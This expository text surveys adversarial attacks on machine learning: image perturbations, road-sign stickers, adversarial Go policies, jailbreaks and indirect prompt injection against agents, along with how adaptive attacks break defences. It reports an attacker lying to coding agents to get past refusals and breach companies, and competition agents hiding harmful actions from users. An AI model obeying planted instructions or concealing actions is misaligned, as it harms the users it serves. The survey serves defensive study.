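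Engstrom and colleagues replied that they meant to attribute only some adversarial examples to useful features, which are patterns that really do predict the label, and never meant to hold the dataset solely responsible. They argued that better training methods will not remove those examples unless the methods also change which patterns the network learns. They saw Nakkiran's result as further support for their account of transfer, because perturbations that contained no useful features didn't transfer.

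The definition of a non-robust feature remains a weak point. Nakkiran considers it empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Engstrom's group agree that the definition needs to be more precise, but argue that their experiments support a stronger conclusion than the definition does. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) addresses part of this problem by distinguishing features that respond to quirks of a dataset from those that look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with patterns people would recognise.

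### Too little data or capacity

A network can also become fragile by fitting its training data too closely. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of the black and white images described above, after giving 10% of them the wrong label. The differences between classes in this task are easy to see and hard to reverse. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, it had to learn an output that changes abruptly between very similar images.

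This shows that overfitting can cause the problem, but more data has not solved it. According to Habibi and colleagues, the largest adversarial training run on CIFAR-10 took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations and used 300 million distinct images, mostly synthetic, compared with 50,000 in the original training set. They cite an analysis that concluded that more computing power alone is unlikely to bring current methods to human-level robustness.

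Increasing a network's capacity, meaning how complex a function it can represent, is not a simple remedy either. Habibi's group designed an experimental network of units that behave like coupled oscillators. Increasing the dimension of each oscillator from two to four improved accuracy on clean images but sharply reduced robust accuracy. The effect of a training method evidently depends on the network. Pretraining the oscillator network to predict one altered view of an image from another raised its robust accuracy by nearly 12 percentage points, but the same method left a standard ResNet with almost none.

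### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In the cat and dog example, a classifier that ignores the texture gains 71 percentage points of accuracy under attack but loses more than 14 on ordinary inputs. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the task itself can force such a trade-off. If an attacker can reverse the best evidence for a label, the most accurate classifier has to use that evidence and a robust one has to give it up. The theoretical model of Ilyas and colleagues leads to the same conclusion.

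A trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not a general law, and real tasks may not require one. Ilyas's group also describe a task in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training finds a fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is both accurate and robust. In Nakkiran's example, a classifier that adds up the values in black and white images separates the two kinds perfectly, with or without an attack. People, too, recognise the panda in both pictures. However, developers currently lose some accuracy when they make models robust. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and the network that Habibi's group built is less accurate on them than large adversarially trained networks.

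### Features packed into too few dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often treat a feature, such as "contains a wheel", as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 500 units can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks store more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features rarely interfere with one another.

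An attacker can exploit overlap between the directions a network uses to represent different features. Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 unrelated features, and the network ignores any wheel reading below 0.2. If an ordinary image contains one of the 50 at full strength (1), the false wheel reading is 0.1 and has no effect. But if an attacker raises all 50 by only 0.1 each, the false reading is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the network responds as if it had detected a wheel. To a person, the change would look like noise, because the features it alters have nothing to do with wheels.

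Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea in small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. They could recalculate the right answer after every perturbation, so they knew that the attacks caused real errors. When they forced 6 classes into 2 dimensions, or 90 into 30, the attacks that PGD found closely matched the direction they had calculated from the overlaps (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions no longer overlapped and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

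The same experiments suggest why an attack built for one network can also work on another. With unrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in a way that left only one good arrangement, separately trained networks all learned it, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Evidence from realistic networks is less direct. Stevinson's group trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer just before the output. One attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. Across attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, one per class. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,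 a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that robustness stayed low at every width. Giving each class its own dimension did not protect these networks, so either overlaps in earlier layers also make them vulnerable or something else does. Stevinson's group claims that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They then applied a sparse autoencoder to versions of a real network, ResNet18, that differed in robustness. A sparse autoencoder tries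 to rebuild a network's internal activity from a small number of features. It did so more accurately for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues reply that other differences between the networks could produce the same result. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to change superposition in a real network to test its effect on robustness.

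*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a different measure, an estimate of how many features a layer effectively uses. It reports that adversarial training raised this number when the task was easy for the size of the network and lowered it when the task was hard. If superposition fully explained these failures, adversarial training should have lowered the number every time.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones at every setting tested. With fewer features to store, the network needed less superposition. The design made this result likely because the attack was large enough to overwhelm any weak feature. The size of the attack was 10% of the average size of an input, or about 1 or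 more, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2. The network also had to reproduce its input, which is a different task from classifying it.

Shi's survey concludes that controlled experiments link superposition to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how often superposition causes it in ordinary deep networks.

### Superhuman players with a blind spot

The board game Go is a favourable place to test whether these failures disappear as models become more capable. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person, their opponents can make only legal moves, and they learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go involves no basic conflict between ordinary and robust performance.

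In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and at 4,096 positions per move it is already much stronger than the best human players.

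| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

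Tseng and colleagues then examined three defences, all of which failed against new attacks:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The original adversary no longer won any games, but a retrained one won up to 92%, for 8% of the computation spent on the defence. Another adversary won 56% of games against a version from May 2024 that examined 65,536 positions per move.
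- Tseng's group put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A newly trained one won 81% at 512 positions, with less than 5% of the defender's computation, but only 4% at 4,096.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. The new program reached the level of top human players, but an adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 positions per move.

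The defences made attacks harder to carry out, and the program learned to beat nearly any attack it had trained against. However, it did not learn to handle slightly different rings, which human players deal with easily. High average skill therefore does not guarantee good play in the worst case, even when designers have tried to ensure it.

### What an attack establishes

The third defence also shows why it is risky to infer a cause from an attack. A Go program without a convolutional network turned out to have the same weakness as programs with one. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might be at fault, which was reasonable because all the vulnerable programs whose design was public used them. Tseng's group now suspect that the cause is training a program only against copies of itself, but they have not tested this. Nakkiran's two attacks on a single network show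 the same difficulty. One relied largely on patterns shared by other networks and the other on quirks of that network alone, but they succeeded almost equally often, so this difference could not be inferred from their success rates.

Networks that are fooled by adversarial examples apparently still respond to some of the same patterns as people. Perturbations designed for machines also swayed the volunteers in the brief-exposure study by Elsayed's group. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a machine would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly more often than chance.

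An attack's success rate also doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Professionals and amateurs had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they found. Ordinary opponents had little reason to build the positions that the ring attack needs, but an adversary using the attack produced them in nearly every game.

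## How attacks reach systems in use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers fed altered inputs directly to a model. Outside the laboratory, an attacker needs a channel to the model, such as a road sign that a car's camera will see, a message to a chatbot, or a web page that an AI agent will read. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as sending emails or running code. The channel limits what the attacker can change, and the system around the model affects whether a wrong output does any harm.

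### Objects in front of a camera

An attacker can put stickers on a road sign to mislead a car's vision system, but can't edit the pixel values its camera produces. The stickers have to keep working as the car approaches and the sign's size, angle and brightness change in the image. Their pattern must be coarse enough for the camera to register and use colours that a printer can reproduce. They must also fit within the sign, because the attacker doesn't control the background.

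Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these conditions into the search. Their method, RP2, starts from many photographs of a sign at different distances and angles, adds cropped and brightened copies, and looks for one set of stickers that works on all of them. Slightly simplified, it minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + N + average over i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

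M is a mask that allows changes only where the stickers will go, and λ weights the size of the change. N grows when the stickers need colours that the printer can't reproduce. Tᵢ tilts and scales the stickers to match photograph xᵢ, and y\* is the attacker's target label, so a lower loss is better for the attacker. To choose where the stickers would go, the group first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with an L1 penalty that concentrated it in a few areas. They then placed stickers on those areas, in shapes that resemble graffiti.

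The group attacked a classifier it had trained on 17 common US signs, with 91% test accuracy. When the group put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away. Some results were close, and in one photograph "Speed Limit 45" got 37% and "Stop" 31%. The group also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and checked every tenth frame. The classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames. Similar stickers succeeded against a second classifier in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

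The attackers had full access to both classifiers and cropped every image by hand, so that the sign appeared as it had during the search. When they cropped the images at random, average success fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. A car also needs an object detector to find the sign before it can classify it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites tests in which the sign stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time, although Eykholt's group soon extended RP2 to attack one.

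Tests on commercial cars have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial sign reader in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how general such results are, using four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including a version of RP2. Because the cars' software is secret, they built each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which made five combinations of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 tests, and the group ran each one three times.

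In 28 of the 30 tests, the attack failed every time. In the other two, it succeeded every time, both times against the stop sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% reported in the original papers. The low average understates the risk for that car, since two of the six attacks on its stop sign function worked. Published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The version of RP2 tested had transferred in fewer than 20% of cases in its original tests, yet it reliably fooled this car. An attack with a published transfer rate of 89.8% failed on all four cars.

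One likely reason for the low rate is that many cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, and drove past the spot up to a minute later. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose the car gets n independent chances, and the attack works on each with probability p. The attack as a whole then succeeds with probability

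pⁿ for hiding a real sign

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for making a fake sign appear

If a car remembers signs and has ten independent chances to detect one, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds overall in only 35% of cases, because it must work every time. A fake sign that fools the car 20% of the time succeeds in 89% of cases, because it needs to work only once. Successive camera frames resemble one another, so the chances are not independent, but hiding a sign is still at least as hard as faking one. Wang and Xie's group calculate that some attacks with apparent success rates of about 50% to 90% would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against such a car, even if the attacker had full access to the model. Eykholt's drive-by result would also look weaker there. The classifier gave a label other than "Speed Limit 45" in 15.2% of the frames, and a single "Stop" among them could have been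 enough for the car to remember the stop sign.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks, while the car that two attacks fooled did have it. The models inside the cars may differ too much from the public detectors for most attacks to transfer. The group also tested the cars only at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park in sunshine, and the low speed gave the cars more time to detect a sign. They did not test fake signs on the cars, although they had calculated that this attack should be easier.

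An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. A driver who relies on the display might then miss a stop sign or drive too fast near a school, but the tests did not measure how drivers, or cars that act on signs by themselves, would respond.

### The user's own message

An attacker can type a jailbreak into a chatbot, which is a prompt that overcomes the model's training to refuse. The output may be fluent text or working code, and the harm comes from what the attacker does with it.

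Refusal training can be brittle. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection that includes plenty of material on dangerous subjects. Its developer then trains it on examples of requests that it should refuse. This makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests, but it doesn't reliably remove the underlying knowledge or add a fixed rule that a separate program enforces. The model has to generalise from the examples, which can't cover every wording, language and context in which somebody might make the same request. As with image classifiers, a good average on test prompts doesn't show how the model will respond to the worst prompt that somebody can find.

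Many requests are also acceptable from one person and harmful from another. A company may hire a specialist to break into its own network, and that specialist needs the same help as a criminal would. The model usually can't check who is asking. It becomes useless for legitimate security work if it refuses all such requests, but attackers can get help by lying if it accepts every claim of permission.

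SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a 2026 case in which a low-skilled attacker used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to break into at least 14 companies and take their data. The malware research group OALABS obtained the attacker's working files, including logs of more than 1,000 sessions with the agents. The prompts were vague and full of typos. Claude objected nine times and Codex once, but the attacker got past these refusals by lying about the purpose of the work. There is no evidence that the attacker made any money, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, notes that the work still had serious gaps.

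In a jailbreak, as in an attack on images, the attacker searches for an input that makes a trained model fail. A jailbreaker can search with a program or by reading each reply and rewording the prompt. In both kinds of attack, inputs that work on one model often work on others. The two differ mostly in how the attacker searches and how to measure success.

An attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts, but a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't make a token 1% more like another one, so the small steps of PGD have no direct equivalent. The gradient can suggest promising replacements, but the attacker has to test them. Computer files pose the same problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the attack uses the gradient to choose which positions to change and which values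 to try, then tests multiple candidates. Testing more candidates helps at first, but the gains soon shrink because the attack has already used the gradient to find the most important positions. The paper adds that an attacker could choose candidates at random instead of using the gradient, and keep the best.

There is no agreed way to measure the size of a change to a text. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a request, and a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning.

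Success is also harder to measure than with an image classifier, where the tester compares two labels. For a jailbreak, a person or another model has to judge whether the reply is harmful, and the result depends on the standard they apply. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests. The model answers 40 without an outright refusal, but only 10 of those answers contain anything useful to a criminal. One grader could report a success rate of 40% and another 10% from the same replies.

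### Content that an agent reads

Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, an indirect prompt injection usually makes the user the victim. The attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or document, and an agent working for someone else reads the instruction and follows it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that the attack may not require any input from the user and that developers cannot permanently "solve" the problem.

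The attack is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just read as one sequence of tokens. Ordinary software keeps program code separate from data, while a language model has to infer from the text which parts are instructions to obey and which are material to work on. Developers can mark the parts and train the model to give them different weight, but the model learns this distinction from examples, much as it learns to refuse.

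Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes a journalist's test of the attack on OpenClaw, an agent program that connects a language model to services such as email. The journalist installed it on a small separate computer with a throwaway email account, some fake files and a Qwen3 model running locally, and had it summarise unread messages every five minutes. An email was enough to compromise the machine. The harm depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only summarise pages might mislead its user, but one that can send emails, run commands or make payments can carry out the attacker's instruction directly.

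### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested this weakness. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it for three weeks with a $40,000 prize fund, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

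Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker control one piece of content that the agent would read. The attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action related to its task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In other scenarios, the attacker tries to make a coding agent that should be fixing a bug add a backdoor to the program.

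The second condition was that the attack stay hidden. Users tend to read only an agent's final answer, because the full record of its actions is long and technical, so the answer had to show no sign that anything had gone wrong. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. The organisers based this threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Seven scenarios used only the program's check, so concealment evidently did not count in them.

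The requirement lowered the reported rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, at 8.5%. It carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for its final answer in about 53% of those cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 0.5%. It met the conditions in only 23.7% of the cases in which it carried out the action, which implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. A company that worries about the action itself, hidden or not, should therefore expect higher rates than the published ones.

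Success also varied with the kind of agent:

| Kind of agent | What it works with | Scenarios | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Software tools for shopping, finance, health care and the home | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | Program files and commands | 15 | 2.51% |

The coding scenarios used records of real coding sessions, whereas a language model simulated parts of some other scenarios. Dziemian's group suggest that the realistic records may resemble the models' safety training data, which would explain the lower rate for coding. If so, some of the difference between coding and the other settings comes from the test's design. The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts on computer use, almost twice its rate on tool use.

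More capable models were not reliably safer. Across all the models, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian's group conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than general ability. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, though, attack success rates fell from 1.3% to 1.0% to 0.5% as capability rose.

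Attacks often transferred from one model to another, but not equally in both directions. The group reran a selection of successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. A set of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The group take this as evidence of a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have made transfer look more common than it otherwise would.

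The organisers warn that their set-up favoured the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to discover or guess details such as the names of the agent's tools. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models, and most models ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode. The results therefore describe models rather than finished products. Dziemian's group call the rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and caution against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

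Calling these rates an "upper bound" is more accurate for the attackers' knowledge than for their skill or persistence. The rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a small number of skilled participants found a large share of the successful attacks. They also count every exploratory try as a failure unless the participant submitted it for judging and it passed. Someone who can try repeatedly is more likely to succeed than the rate per attempt suggests. If attempts were independent, 100 tries at 0.5% each would give a 39% chance of at least one success. Participants got Claude Opus 4.5 to fail in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the participants had apparently not run out of attacks that worked.

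Anthropic, whose models had the lowest rates, proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design and the paper. The organisers took steps against bias, such as hiding the models' names from participants and shuffling their order, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. A more important limit is that all 13 models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to their successors.

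### What real attackers do

Much of the research described so far assumes an attacker who computes gradients or sends thousands of queries. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simpler methods. The group, which included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues add that they could not trace any real incident to adversarial examples.

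The researchers then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages that imitate a company to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade the detector. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23) or cropped it (20), among other methods. None of these methods requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades.

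Real systems also make the more elaborate attacks difficult. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content with the kind of model that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer removed it, and the response may come late or vary from one attempt to the next. An attack that needs thousands of quick answers would probably fail at the first layer.

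The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the two winners needed only 320 queries but took 42 days. One person working alone achieved the same result in 12 days with 608 queries, an approach a criminal would presumably prefer. The winners had planned to train a copy of the detectors, as Papernot's group did, but decided it would take too many queries.

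Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that rudimentary methods fool many vision models, and recommends testing these methods first. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers can't see the gradients of a system that detects network intrusions, and that outsiders normally can't query it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics had staged some of them, with no sign that anyone else would want to.

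The phishing study has a weakness, however, because it covered only pages about which the detector was uncertain. An attacker who computes gradients has good reason to aim for a confident wrong answer, and the detector would have let such a page through without showing it to an analyst. Apruzzese's group acknowledge a different problem, that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it. They are confident that simple methods are common, but in their slides they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers ever compute gradients.

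The incidents of 2025 and 2026 support their view of the methods. The attacker who broke into 14 companies needed only a false explanation, and most of the injections researchers have found on the web are plain sentences. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on two searches for planted instructions. Google scanned an archive that collects two to three billion public web pages a month, and the security company Forcepoint searched live sites. Many of the instructions were pranks or harmless requests, such as telling an agent to change its tone. Others tried to make agents delete files or reveal access keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes an injection with full instructions for a $5,000 payment.

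Finding such an instruction doesn't show that any agent obeyed it. Google considered one of the destructive examples unlikely to work and thought that most came from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking. But it found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) later reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August.

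Researchers have shown that planted instructions can do serious damage to widely used products. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes a demonstration in which an email made ChatGPT leak private data from services the user had connected to it. The attack got around protection that OpenAI had added against an earlier attack of this kind. The researcher, Zvika Babo of the security company Radware, reported it in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

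Apruzzese's objection is therefore a reason not to treat small, carefully computed changes as the main danger to systems in use, but a much weaker reason to think those systems are safe. A blurred logo is also an adversarial example in the broad sense, because the phisher chose it to make the detector fail. Language models have made such simple attacks more useful, because an attacker can now write an instruction in ordinary English and an agent may carry it out.

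The number of known incidents is probably an underestimate, at least for prompt injection. Google's archive leaves out the major social media sites, where anyone can post text that an agent might read. A successful attack may also go unreported because the victim doesn't notice it. In the competition, most successful attacks had to end with an answer that looked normal to the user.

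## How robustness is tested and improved

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because the tester may have chosen a weak attack or one that doesn't suit the defence. Measured robust accuracy often falls when someone tries harder to break the defence.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation by working out why earlier attacks on it had failed. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer has adjusted it to the model and defence under test. Many defences that withstand ready-made attacks fail against adaptive ones.

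Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how common this was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness, but inputs that fooled the model still existed. The researchers broke six of these seven defences completely and one partly. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the two that didn't rely on this effect, held up.

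Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. By then the problem was well known, and the developers of these defences had tried adaptive attacks themselves but had evidently stopped too early.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

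Two of the defences add text to the prompt that reminds the model of the user's real request. A fixed set of known injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time. Filters are separate classifiers that check text for signs of an attack. Three of the four tested let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%.

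A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the two runs. It relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about it and 95% when the attacker did. This is a good reason to follow Kerckhoffs's rule and test a defence against someone who knows how it works.

The group also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer who tested only with the automated search would have missed weak points in nearly a third of these scenarios.

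These rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the benchmarks its own developers had used. The rates also don't show that the attacks needed little computing power. The group deliberately gave the attacker plenty, to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A defence that only increases the computing power an attack needs would fail this test, although it might still stop many real attackers.

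### A standard minimum test

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two testers may get different results from the same model. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed test that anyone can run. It combines four attacks on image classifiers: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The tester has no settings to choose, so a badly chosen step size can't make a defence look strong. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, for all but one, measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

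RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also records the result of any adaptive attack that lowers a model's accuracy further. The table shows some of its entries for CIFAR-10, where attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (an L-infinity limit).

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
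|---|---|---|---|
| First place, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place, MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry's method, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to the first-place model. This seems to raise robust accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points under AutoAttack alone, but an adaptive attack shows a small loss instead. The operation seems to have made failing inputs harder for AutoAttack to find, without removing them. The stable neural ODE lost seven points when testers attacked it with images generated using the model it was based on. Four other published defences in the ranking keep less than 1.4% robust accuracy even under the standard test.

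AutoAttack is useful for ruling out weak defences, but a model that does well under it still needs an adaptive test. People who quote AutoAttack rankings don't always make this distinction. In *VanillaBench*, for example, Bunzel (2026) calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. Habibi's group measured 76.63% for their oscillator network, but this is not a new record because they used a different version of AutoAttack.

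The ranking covers small changes to small images. In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) concludes that common measures of robustness are poor indicators of how models perform against real-world attacks. The tests on commercial cars also suggest this.

### Counting attempts

Success rates for language models usually describe a single attempt. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is, as with the fake road signs,

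1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes figures that can be compared with this formula. Anthropic ran attacks from a prompt injection benchmark built with Gray Swan, the organiser of the 2026 competition, and a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 1 − 0.969^15 = 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark, which shows a gap that grows with the number of attempts.

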